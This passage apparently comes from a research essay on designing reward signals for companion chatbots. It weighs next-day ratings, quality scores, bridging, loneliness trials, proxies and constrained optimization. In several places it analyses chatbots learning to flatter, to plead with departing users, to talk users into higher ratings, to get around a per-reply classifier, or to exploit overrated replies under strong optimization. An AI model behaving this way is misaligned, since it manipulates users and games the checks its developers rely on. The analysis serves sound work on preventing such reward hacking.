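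Someone who is furious at midnight may judge a reply differently the next week. A developer could ask the user to rate the reply at both times, treat the two ratings as if they came from different people, and reward replies that get approval both times. This avoids having a stranger read the conversation.

But the chatbot's influence at midnight may last the week, so the user's two ratings aren't independent the way a Republican's and a Democrat's are. Bridging also gives the angry user a say that they perhaps shouldn't have. Suppose a blunt reply gets 0.2 at midnight and 0.9 a week later, while a vague one gets 0.6 both times. The averages are 0.55 and 0.6, so bridging ranks the vague reply higher, although the blunt one has the higher later rating. If only the reflective self's interests count, as Kleinberg and colleagues assume, a developer who can get later ratings should use them alone.

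Bridging between the people in a conflict seems the most promising of the three, because they really disagree and flattering the user suppresses the absent person's viewpoint. But it applies to the smallest share of conversations.

### Grief, private taste and plain facts

In some conversations, only the user needs to approve of the reply. After a father's death, one user may want the chatbot to talk about heaven and another may find that unbearable. A bridging reward would favour something both could accept, perhaps "I'm so sorry for your loss", even when the chatbot has enough information to tell which reply the user would prefer. The same is true of humour, pet names and fantasy elements in role-play stories, and a companion that avoided everything some other user might dislike would be dull.

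For matters of taste, the term that Community Notes leaves out is the useful one. A developer could put part of it back:

score for this user = iₙ + α × fᵤ × fₙ

With α at 0, this is pure bridging, and with α at 1 it is ordinary personalization. Suppose a reply about heaven has a general approval of 0.6 and a viewpoint of 0.4, and a plain condolence has a general approval of 0.65 and a viewpoint of 0. For a religious user with a viewpoint of +1, the condolence scores 0.65 whatever α is. The reply about heaven scores 0.6 when α is 0 and 0.8 when α is 0.5, so even partial personalization changes which reply is chosen.

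This works only if the viewpoint dimension measures taste in religion. If it measures taste for validation, the same adjustment gives flattery to the people who like it most. A companion would probably need several viewpoint dimensions, some for personalization and others for bridging, and much more data than a one-dimensional model requires. Someone would also have to decide which differences are harmless tastes, and that would reopen much of the argument over quality standards.

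Bridging is also a poor guide when one side is wrong. DiResta built an AI note writer to correct election rumours before the 2026 midterms, and concluded that "consensus has its limits". A true correction can fail to appear because too few people on one side rate it as helpful. A companion chatbot might face a similar problem when a user wants to stop taking medication after an organ transplant. People may disagree about how gently to answer, and bridging could help choose the tone, but the warning against stopping should not depend on whether both kinds of rater like it.

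## Effects on well-being over weeks and months

A developer who wants a companion chatbot to make people less lonely could survey users about their loneliness and train the chatbot to reduce the loneliness they report. User-level surveys like this are closer to the real goal than any rating of a single reply, but when platforms used them to test changes to feeds, users' answers stayed almost the same.

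### What changes to a feed can move

Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically shift broad outcomes, such as well-being and political polarization, by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Neither Facebook's 2018 survey of 100,000 people nor the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found an effect on well-being. Satisfaction with the platform is also hard to change. One internal Facebook document described measures of users' sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

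Narrower questions work better than questions about general well-being. One platform at the workshop said it was possible to reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but quite difficult to increase general well-being. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but well-being did not change. In a 2020 experiment, recent changes to Instagram made the bullying that people reported less severe but no less common.

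A product can strongly affect a specific experience, but it has only a small influence on well-being, which also depends on health, money and family. If a change improves a specific experience by 0.2 standard deviations (SD), and each SD of that experience adds 0.1 SD to well-being, then well-being rises by only 0.02 SD. For a companion chatbot, a question about a specific experience might ask whether the chatbot made it hard to leave in the past week, or whether the user stayed up later than they meant to. These example questions are guesses by analogy with feeds.

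### How many people a trial needs

Small effects require large trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, at the usual 5% threshold, a researcher needs about this many people in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

| Effect (SD) | People per group |
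| --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 170 |
| 0.2 | 390 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 |

Surveying the same people beforehand reduces the number needed to 1 − r² times the figure in the table, where r is the correlation between their earlier and later answers. With a correlation of 0.8, detecting an effect of 0.05 SD takes about 2,300 people per group instead of 6,300.

Other statistical requirements raise the number of participants needed. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) planned for 380 people per group to have at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 SD after correcting for testing several outcomes. Their five-day trial at Google DeepMind compared chatbots that had access to personal details about the user with one that didn't. Changes in how close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it came more from repeated use than from personalization,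 so a test of one conversation would have missed them.

### Why a null result can miss an effect on society

Experiments on feeds miss effects that reach both the treatment and control groups, as when publishers adapt to a new ranking. Trials of companion chatbots could miss effects on users' friends in the same way. If half the students in a school take their troubles to a chatbot, the other students may also get fewer calls from friends. Both groups could become lonelier while the difference between them stayed near zero. This is an inference, and no chatbot trial has tested it.

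A small average effect can matter across a large population. Suppose one user in ten is severely lonely, loneliness scores follow a bell curve, and a chatbot makes everyone 0.05 SD lonelier. The share of users who are severely lonely would rise from 10% to 10.9%, which is about 900,000 more people among 100 million users. The same average could also come from an effect of 0.5 SD on a tenth of users and none on the rest. Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms disagree about how often effects are concentrated like this.

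None of this is evidence that feeds or chatbots do harm society. It means that individual-level experiments can't rule it out.

### Trials that compared different chatbots

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with 981 people. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice, which made nine groups. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

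In the March 2025 version of the paper, people who used voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, after the researchers controlled for time spent chatting. That adjustment is a problem because the type of chatbot affected how long people talked. The average was 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text, so comparing people who chatted for six minutes a day means comparing typical users of the engaging voice with unusually keen users of text. If keen users tend to be lonelier, voice would look better than text even if it had no effect.

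In the abstract of a revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Both versions report that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. The researchers didn't assign how much people used it, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT helped or harmed its users overall.

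In a UK trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) changed the personality of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity while it wrote. Varying the pattern's strength from −1 to +1 shifted the model's manner from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Each of the 2,028 adults in the trial talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional or political topics.

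The study measured "liking", how pleasant people found the conversations, separately from "wanting", how much they wished to continue. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones.

| Outcome | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| How engaging it was, first conversation (0–100) | +11 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth conversation (0–100) | +4 |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 points |
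| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after the month | +0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |

The relationship-seeking versions became less appealing, but people grew sadder about parting from them as the weeks passed. Much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. The null result on emotional health is unusually informative because the margin of error excludes a benefit or harm much above 0.05 SD. Since both groups used a chatbot, this result applies only to the chatbot's manner and not to the effect of using one at all.

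Kirk and colleagues also classified individuals by the direction of their trends and found that wanting rose while liking fell in 23% of them. Noisy ratings would put some people in this category by chance, so that share means little by itself. The difference between the randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern.

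Moderately relationship-seeking models, at a strength of about 0.5, produced both the most liking and the most attachment. The median model released in 2025 scored 0.28 on the same scale. A developer who tuned a chatbot for immediate appeal would therefore probably move it towards the setting that also creates the most attachment, without improving users' health.

People who discussed emotional topics finished the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 SD. The researchers compared both groups with 1,506 people in another study who had talked to the chatbot only once. The politics group had better emotional health than the people who had a single conversation, while the emotional-topics group was no different from them. This suggests that emotional conversations failed to help more than they caused harm, although the researchers didn't randomly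 assign people between the two studies.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did find an effect on people's social lives. They assigned 1,364 US adults either to discuss personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or to have no chatbot. People who had the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it. But they rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 among people who had the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 SD. They did not spend less time with others.

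If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 340 people, enough to detect an effect of roughly 0.21 standard deviations by a simple power calculation. Effects that only just reach significance tend to be overestimates, so the true effect may be smaller.

In another of their studies, which had 1,099 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other person in a quarrel more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one did. The live chats that Cheng and colleagues studied had no neutral chatbot, so the disapproving replies may have caused some of the gap in users' willingness to repair a relationship.

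### Trials with a group that had no chatbot

The most favourable results come from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), which measured loneliness before and after people used a companion. A single session reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another experiment, the reductions continued over a week. Feeling heard seemed to account for much of the benefit.

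Later trials looked for effects that lasted beyond the conversation. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned people to ten minutes a day of either Replika or word games. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC, 2026) describes a trial at the University of British Columbia in which new students spent each day's session texting a supportive chatbot, texting another student or writing one sentence in a journal. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Flourish, the wellness app that did not manipulate departing users in the audit of goodbyes. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) paid regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants.

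| Trial | People | Length | Comparison | Result for loneliness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | 3 weeks | Replika or word games | No significant difference |
| UBC | 296 students | 2 weeks | Chatbot, human peer or journal | Only texting a peer reduced it |
| Cachia and colleagues | 486 students | 6 weeks | Flourish or a waiting list | Fell slightly faster with the app |
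| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users | 2 weeks | No AI for 14 days or for 1 day | Fell by 0.10 SD more after 14 days |

The Replika result is only weak evidence that the chatbot has no effect. Just 155 people finished the trial, and by the simple formula, a trial that size could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more.

The UBC trial appears to contradict De Freitas and colleagues, who found a chatbot about as good as a person. The trial's chatbot, Sam, followed principles from relationship research (Li, 2025, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*). It still did no better than the journal, while texting a peer reduced loneliness by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The comparison may have favoured the human pairs. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment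 and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that they had met briefly in person, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations.

Timing probably explains part of the conflict. People can feel less lonely just after a chat, but two weeks later be as lonely as they were before it. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found in one trial that the warmer models improved people's mood after a conversation but not their health after a month.

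Flourish did better, perhaps because it directs users towards other people. Its chatbot suggests activities such as paying someone a compliment, and students typically spent only 5 to 20 minutes a week on the app. By the sixth week they reported more positive feelings than the waiting-list group (a difference of 0.33 SD). Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly. People on a waiting list know they are not getting the app, which can inflate its apparent benefit. Two of the authors work for the company. A third, De Freitas, advises it and owns shares in it, which is also relevant to his audit of goodbyes.

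In the deactivation trial, people who gave up AI for two weeks saw others in person more often and felt better supported. Some asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from ChatGPT. Two weeks after the ban ended, the group that had given up AI was still less lonely than the comparison group, by 0.16 SD, but its broader well-being didn't change. Most participants mainly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. The trial is therefore better evidence about losing small everyday contacts than about companionship.

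The result is also somewhat fragile. Zhao and colleagues had planned to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times what they found, and relied on repeated surveys for the precision needed to detect a smaller one. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, who stood to earn far more. An analysis that adjusted for the uneven dropout gave similar estimates.

Flourish found less loneliness with an AI product added, and the deactivation trial found less with AI taken away. These results are compatible if the effect depends on whether the product leads users towards other people or replaces those people, though neither trial tested that explanation directly.

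### What surveys of Character.AI users can't settle

The trials last weeks, and most of the participants hadn't sought out a companion. Surveys of existing users cover people who had. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, a Stanford survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and that those who did so reported lower well-being. Diyi Yang, one of the researchers, told Stanford (2026) that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI".

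A survey at one point in time can't support that conclusion. Having few friends could both lower someone's well-being and lead them to a chatbot, which would produce the same pattern even if the chatbot did nothing or helped a little. The 237 people who donated chat logs also reported lower well-being than other participants and said they disclosed more to chatbots. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but only for characteristics they had measured.

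In a follow-up study without random assignment, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They found no significant direct link between use at the start and well-being a year later, but they did find small indirect links of 0.02 to 0.03 SD, because people who had used chatbots intensively tended to keep doing so, and continued use was associated with lower well-being. Heavier users also spent less time with people in person, which statistically accounted for much of that association.

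But the second survey measured current chatbot use, time with other people and well-being all at the same time. Someone who became depressed during the year might have withdrawn from friends and then talked to a chatbot more. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes another year-long study, in which loneliness predicted later use of chatbots for companionship and such use predicted later loneliness. This suggests that each influences the other. If so, a correlation between them can't show how strong each influence is.

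### Well-being as a check on other signals

Measures of well-being are too slow and noisy to use for rewarding individual replies. The UK trial collected more than 37,000 ratings of conversations, but the average difference between groups on its health surveys was indistinguishable from zero. It is also hard to tell which replies affected a score taken at the end of a month (the credit-assignment problem).

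These measures are better suited to long holdout tests, in which the company surveys both groups at the start and the end. The company should also contact people who have stopped using the app. An in-app survey would miss them, whether they left because they had made friends or because the conversations were making them miserable.

Instead of requiring proof of benefit, a company could keep a new version only if a test showed that it was no more than 0.05 SD worse than the old one. If the two versions are equal, the test needs about 6,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of meeting that standard. Without such a margin, a company could run a small trial, find no significant harm and declare the chatbot safe.

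Those 6,300 are only the people who respond, so if one in ten does, the company must invite 63,000 per group. The people who respond may still differ between groups. A large company can manage this, but a small one probably can't. Results also arrive late. Meta released eight versions of its companion characters in about nine months, so by the end of a six-month test it would have replaced the tested version several times. The result would be more useful for judging a general approach, such as a warmer manner, than for approving a single release.

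Faster checks can run between the long-term ones. Cunningham and colleagues report that one platform recommended session-level surveys, which are broader than questions about one post but narrower than questions about life in general. Some platforms ask about the previous session when the user next opens the app. A companion could do the same, but people who never returned wouldn't answer.

### When a faster measure can stand in for well-being

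Developers would still like something they can measure in a week that predicts loneliness in six months. It isn't enough that the two go together across users. Cheerful people may both enjoy their chats and have more friends, yet making the chats more enjoyable needn't bring anyone friends. What matters is whether changes to the chatbot that improve the fast measure also improve the slow one:

effect on well-being = b × (effect on the stand-in) + (effect by other routes)

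Here b is how much well-being changes when the chatbot raises the stand-in by one unit. The stand-in works if b is reasonably stable and the chatbot has little effect on well-being by other routes. Suppose b is 0.1 and a new version improves mood after conversations by 0.20 SD, which adds 0.02 SD to well-being. If the new version also takes up evenings that people would have spent with friends, and this lowers well-being by 0.05 SD, they end up 0.03 SD worse off. Their mood scores would still improve, and detecting the harm directly would take about 17,400 people per group.

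The chatbot trials include failures of this kind. In the UK trial, the relationship-seeking models did better on mood and engagement without a detectable gain in health. Ibrahim and colleagues found a worse failure, in which the sycophantic chatbot made people feel more understood by the AI but less satisfied with the people around them. Rewarding a chatbot for making people feel understood could therefore also reward it for lowering that satisfaction.

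To validate a stand-in, a company would need many long experiments, perhaps 20, each comparing a different change to the chatbot with a holdout group. It would estimate each change's effect on the stand-in after a week and on loneliness after six months, then check whether the first effect predicted the second. It should use different people for the two estimates. Otherwise, a group that by chance contains more cheerful people will score better on both measures, making the stand-in look accurate even if it isn't. Splitting each group in half and measuring one outcome in each half removes this error but requires more people.

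The trials suggest some candidate measures. In the deactivation study, changes after one week in how much people socialized and how satisfied they were with it statistically accounted for part of the later fall in loneliness. This was an exploratory analysis of one experiment, so it justifies testing those measures but doesn't validate them. Satisfaction with human company may be the better measure, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that it fell while the time people spent with others stayed the same.

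Even a validated proxy for well-being can fail once developers train a chatbot on it, because they validated it only on the kinds of changes they had already tried. A chatbot rewarded for users' satisfaction with their friends might learn to encourage users to see those friends, or it might learn to talk users into giving higher ratings. Developers would need to continue some long holdout tests after training begins and keep measuring loneliness separately.

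## Combining the signals into a training objective

A developer has to combine several signals, because users give a thumbs-up before anyone can tell whether a reply helped, and loneliness surveys come too late to train on. Each signal can be used at any of the four levels that Cunningham and colleagues distinguish. The table shows a suggested way to divide the signals among these levels for a companion chatbot. The division is an extrapolation from the results on feeds and a few chatbot experiments, and nobody has tested the whole arrangement.

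| Level | Signals to use | Why they fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for a reply | Quality score, predicted next-day rating, perhaps a little of the immediate rating; predicted approval from both sides when the user describes a quarrel | A developer can attach them to a single reply |
| Test before launch | Real next-day ratings, fresh human grades, reports of specific problems such as finding it hard to leave | They can expose errors in the reward model within a week or two |
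| Long holdout | Loneliness, satisfaction with friends, retention | They change slowly and need large groups |
| Company goal | Retention, with a limit on harm to well-being | Return visits alone can't separate help from dependence |

Retention needs the second condition in the bottom row partly because Zhang and colleagues linked sustained use of Character.AI to lower well-being, though they couldn't show that the use caused it.

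A signal can also move up the table as evidence accumulates. The ICML 2026 paper *Position* recommends using follow-up surveys for evaluation first and training on them only after someone has validated them.

### Signals to monitor but not reward

Engagement and immediate ratings are easy to game, because a chatbot can raise both with its next sentence. They can still be informative if the chatbot wasn't trained on them. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, ratings given straight after the chat tracked customers' benefit when the chatbot was trained on hindsight ratings (p = 0.0005). When it was trained on immediate ratings, the researchers found no significant relationship (p = 0.47). This suggests that training on the immediate rating made it a worse measure of benefit.

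Thumbs-up clicks have a related problem. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, value judgments that were not their own, or actions at odds with their values. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Even the most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary conversations.

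Approval was below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice or judgment and often regretted it, but above average when they had adopted a false belief. A next-day rating might therefore reveal a message that someone regrets sending, but not a conspiracy theory they still believe. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated different replies.

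A monitored signal is most useful as a warning. If a new version makes conversations 20% longer or shorter, the team should read a sample of them before releasing it. Shorter conversations, for example, may mean that the chatbot has become abrupt. If the team instead releases whichever version scores highest on the signal, it is optimizing the signal rather than monitoring it.

### Weights and limits

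A weighted sum, like the one that ranks a feed, lets a high score on one signal make up for a low score on another. That is reasonable for balancing brevity against detail, but it is a poor way to prevent manipulation. Suppose pleading with a departing user adds 0.3 to the rest of the reward and the developer subtracts a penalty of 0.2. The chatbot still gains 0.1 each time, so it learns to plead.

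A hard limit rules out this trade. In the version that *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes, the developer maximizes some objectives and sets minimum thresholds for others. Algorithms often enforce such a limit through a penalty that adjusts itself. *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes this method for a reward that combines engagement, emotional and safety terms. In simplified form:

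objective = average reward − λ × (average cost − d)

The developer could limit the share of goodbyes at which the chatbot pleads, setting d to the highest share it will accept, say one in 1,000. The algorithm raises λ while the chatbot is over the limit and lowers it when the chatbot is under. In the example, λ rises until it passes 0.3, when the penalty for pleading exceeds the reward gained from it. The developer has to choose an acceptable rate but doesn't have to guess the right penalty.

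The adjustment to λ can lag. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that one way of computing λ keeps it high for too long after the model has met the limit, and low for too long after the model stops meeting it. A companion might then stay overcautious for a while, or be slow to correct a new fault.

A more serious weakness is that d applies to an average. Suppose 2% of users reward bad advice, as in one of Williams and colleagues' simulations, and everyone talks to the chatbot equally often. The chatbot could manipulate half of those users in every conversation and still meet an overall limit of 1%. The developer could set separate limits for vulnerable groups, if it can identify them, or check every reply and reject any that fails. Checking every reply is stricter, but it relies on a classifier that the chatbot may learn to get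 around. It also needs a safe fallback for when every draft fails.

### Three replies to the same message

Suppose a user writes that a friend forgot their birthday and that they want to end the friendship. One draft says the friend never deserved them. Another sympathizes and asks whether the friend might have had a reason. A third tells them to discuss it with a counsellor. The developer scores the drafts with this formula:

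reward = 0.2 × immediate rating + 0.5 × next-day rating + 0.3 × quality score

All the scores below are invented.

| Reply | Immediate rating | Next-day rating | Quality score | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flattering | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.47 |
| Warm and candid | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.78 |
| Blunt referral | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 |

The flattering reply ranks first on the immediate rating, and the blunt referral ranks first on quality. The warm, candid reply ranks first only on the next-day rating, but it ranks first when the signals are combined because it does well on all three.

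The exact weights matter little here. If the other two weights keep their proportions, flattery ranks first only when the immediate rating has more than 69% of the total weight, and the referral ranks first only when quality has more than 77%. Dropping the immediate rating leaves the order unchanged, so a cautious developer could use that rating only for monitoring.

The accuracy of the scores matters much more. Users never see most of the drafts that a chatbot writes in training, so a model has to predict their next-day ratings. Suppose this model has learned too much from immediate reactions and predicts 0.9 for the flattering reply and 0.6 for the candid one. Their rewards become 0.72 and 0.68, so training favours flattery. The candid reply's true lead was 0.31. Because the next-day rating has a weight of 0.5, the choice reverses if the model overestimates the flattering reply's rating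 relative to the candid one's by more than 0.62.

A minimum quality score would prevent this mistake. If the developer rejects any reply that scores below 0.4, the flattering reply is excluded, however high its predicted rating.

A weak predictor can also reduce the influence of the next-day term. The standard deviation of well-calibrated predictions equals that of the real ratings multiplied by the correlation between the two. Suppose both the immediate and next-day ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2 across replies. With a correlation of 0.2, typical of survey predictors on feeds, the predicted next-day ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.04, or 0.02 after multiplying by their weight of 0.5. If the model predicts immediate ratings with a correlation of 0.6, those predictions have a standard deviation of 0.12, or 0.024 after multiplying by their weight of 0.2. The immediate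 rating then influences training more than the next-day rating does, even though its weight is less than half as large. The developer could raise the next-day weight to compensate, but this would also magnify the predictor's errors.

### How strong optimization finds the errors

If the predictor overrates every reply by 0.2, the error is harmless, because each reward rises by 0.1 and the order stays the same. The damage comes from errors that favour particular kinds of reply. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about constant errors and adds that an imperfect reward need not lead to a decline at all.

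*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a model writes one of three replies. The reward combines the reply's true acceptability with an irrelevant feature that the reward model wrongly scores as quality.

| Reply | How often the model writes it | True acceptability | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
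| Bad, but overrated | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

In ordinary use this reward looks sound, because it ranks the good reply above the mediocre one and the bad reply hardly ever appears. Best-of-n selection changes that as the number of drafts grows. These averages follow from the example's numbers:

| Drafts per message | Average reward | Average true acceptability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
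| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

Choosing among four drafts helps because the choice is mostly between good and mediocre replies. With 64 drafts, the bad reply appears at least once 73% of the time and is chosen whenever it appears. Between 16 and 64 drafts, the average reward hardly changes, but the replies get much worse.

Reinforcement learning can have the same problem if the penalty for moving away from the starting model is too small. With the usual measure of distance, a penalty weight (β) of 0.1 would let the bad reply grow from 2% to about 4% of the chatbot's replies, and a weight of 0.005 would let it reach 69%.

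Whether more optimization helps or hurts depends partly on how extreme the predictor's errors can be. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimization stays useful when extreme real quality is more common than extreme error. As large errors become relatively more common, further optimization first stops helping and then does harm. For companion chatbots, extreme errors may be more common than extreme quality. There is probably a limit to how good a reply to "I had a bad day" can be, but a predictor could badly overrate an odd reply. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that strong optimization moves a model towards replies that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the evaluator's scores are least reliable.

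New ratings help because they cover the replies that the chatbot has started to write. Nie and colleagues report that one of Meta's reward models became outdated quickly. On stored conversations, it picked the annotators' preferred reply 72.5% of the time in its newest batch of training data, from September 2024, but 57.2% in the October batch. On conversations that annotators held themselves, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, about the same as guessing. A developer can update a predictor of next-day ratings almost continuously, but a predictor of loneliness in six months would always be trained on data from a version of the chatbot that users no longer have.

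Developers can also stop training early, as Meta tries to do with its limit on reward-model win rates. The more uncertain the prediction, the earlier they should stop.

### Competing views of the right objective

None of this determines what the objective should be. *Position* argues for long-term well-being and asks providers to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode trained and tested for that goal. The earlier abstract on its conference page called more broadly for the field to reconsider its training objectives altogether.

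Its best argument is that harm can accumulate over many reasonable replies. For example, someone keeps asking a chatbot whether ambiguous romantic signals mean anything, and it keeps suggesting that the other person is probably just busy. Each answer is fine, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the relationship. This harm would not show up in ratings of single replies.

*Position* proposes three kinds of training signal, with very different costs:

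- **Markers in each reply** are the cheapest. A judge scores behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone live with uncertainty.
- **Forecasts** cost more. A model predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out, and each reply earns the change in that forecast. If the forecast rises from 0.5 to 0.6 after one reply and falls to 0.4 after the next, the replies earn +0.1 and −0.2.
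- **Comparisons of whole conversations** cost the most. The developer collects outcomes over time and trains the chatbot towards conversations that led to less regret or greater clarity.

Forecasts help divide credit among replies, but as the paper acknowledges, someone still has to specify which outcome matters. The markers also need to be checked against real outcomes. The paper responds to the objection that long-term measurement is noisy and intrusive by proposing voluntary, minimal follow-ups and pointing out that engagement already shapes people's lives without any such audit. This is a good reason to run the experiment, but it doesn't show that the training would work.

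Others would let users define the target. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "consented guidance", in which people authorize a system to help them act on their own higher-order goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. Sharma and colleagues similarly warn that an AI system may disempower users if it substitutes its own value judgments for theirs, even with good intentions.

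This view has the strongest claim to legitimacy because people want different amounts of solitude, romance and candour. A goal such as "I want to start seeing friends again" also gives the developer a specific standard for judging replies. *Position* accepts much of this. It proposes that the chatbot tie any pushback to the user's stated goals and let the user overrule it. But many people open a companion app without a goal, and a chatbot can influence the goals they state later. Sharma and colleagues add that in an acute crisis, immediate safety should come before empowerment.

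A developer could also train on written principles and keep users' reactions out of the reward. In one such method, a model criticizes its own replies against a list of principles, and the developer uses the results as training data. The best argument for this approach is that, as with any quality score, influencing users doesn't increase the reward. The approach also reduces the need to collect intimate information.

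But general principles may miss specific faults. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had the model choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts, which were designed to draw out disempowering replies. Giving it more replies to choose from made little difference to how often it chose a disempowering one. A developer would have to name the fault in the principles, and would still need users' answers in launch tests and holdouts to find out whether they were better off.

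Companies that make entertainment products can defend optimizing for engagement itself. Nie and colleagues argue that an assistant needs to be knowledgeable and truthful, whereas a social chatbot needs to hold an engaging, human-like conversation, for which there is no objective test. This is reasonable for a comic character or a detective story. Readers don't expect a novel to make them less lonely, and a chatbot that kept interrupting the plot to ask users about their friends would be annoying.

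The argument is weaker when the same character talks to someone who is grieving, and Meta describes its product as including social connection and well-being. The experiments on goodbyes also showed that people can stay longer without enjoying themselves more. A better reward for fiction would be the user's rating of the story the next day, with the same limits on pleading and manipulation as for any other companion.

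The main disagreement is over who decides when a user's wishes conflict with the developer's standard. In role-play and matters of taste, the user is usually the better judge. Written limits make more sense for goodbyes, deception and dangerous plans, where a user's immediate reaction is least reliable. Long-term well-being can't yet replace user judgment or written limits as a reward, but developers can use it to check whether they are working.

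### Settings and defaults

Nearly everyone in this debate likes the idea of letting users choose, but few people change their settings. Cunningham and colleagues cite rates for hiding like counts of 0.72% when users had to opt in and 35% when hiding was the default. Among 10 million users, that would be 72,000 people with opt-in and 3.5 million with hiding as the default.

This is a problem for an opt-in well-being mode. If people responded to it as they did to like counts, fewer than one in 100 would turn it on, and those most attached to a flattering companion might be the least likely to do so. *Position* acknowledges that defaults and labels can steer users and says providers should audit them.

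Making controls easier to find helps, though probably not enough. One platform at the workshop increased use of its controls as much as tenfold with measures such as prompting people or showing the control on each post. A tenfold increase from 0.72% would still be only about 7%. According to Meta's documents from 2022, young users also rarely changed their settings and found trying to change their notifications overwhelming.

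On the other hand, when like counts were hidden by default, 65% of people chose to show them. A default can therefore protect many people without deciding for everyone. A companion app could set a default time limit, perhaps a reminder after an hour, and let adults change or remove it. It could apply a stricter limit immediately but wait until the next day to loosen or remove one, so that users can't remove the limit on impulse mid-conversation. The delay follows from Kleinberg and colleagues' distinction between impulsive and reflective choices, but nobody appears to have tested it on a companion.

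Candour should probably be on by default too, with a separate setting for tone. Someone who wants gentle wording may still want to hear that they were unfair to a friend, and a single "be nicer" setting could make the chatbot less honest as well as less blunt.

The chatbot could also ask about these settings in conversation. Workshop participants doubted that people would write full sentences to an AI assistant on a feed, but companion users already write to their chatbots this way. The developer should set the wording of the question in advance, because a chatbot that writes its own could steer users toward the answer that earns it more reward.

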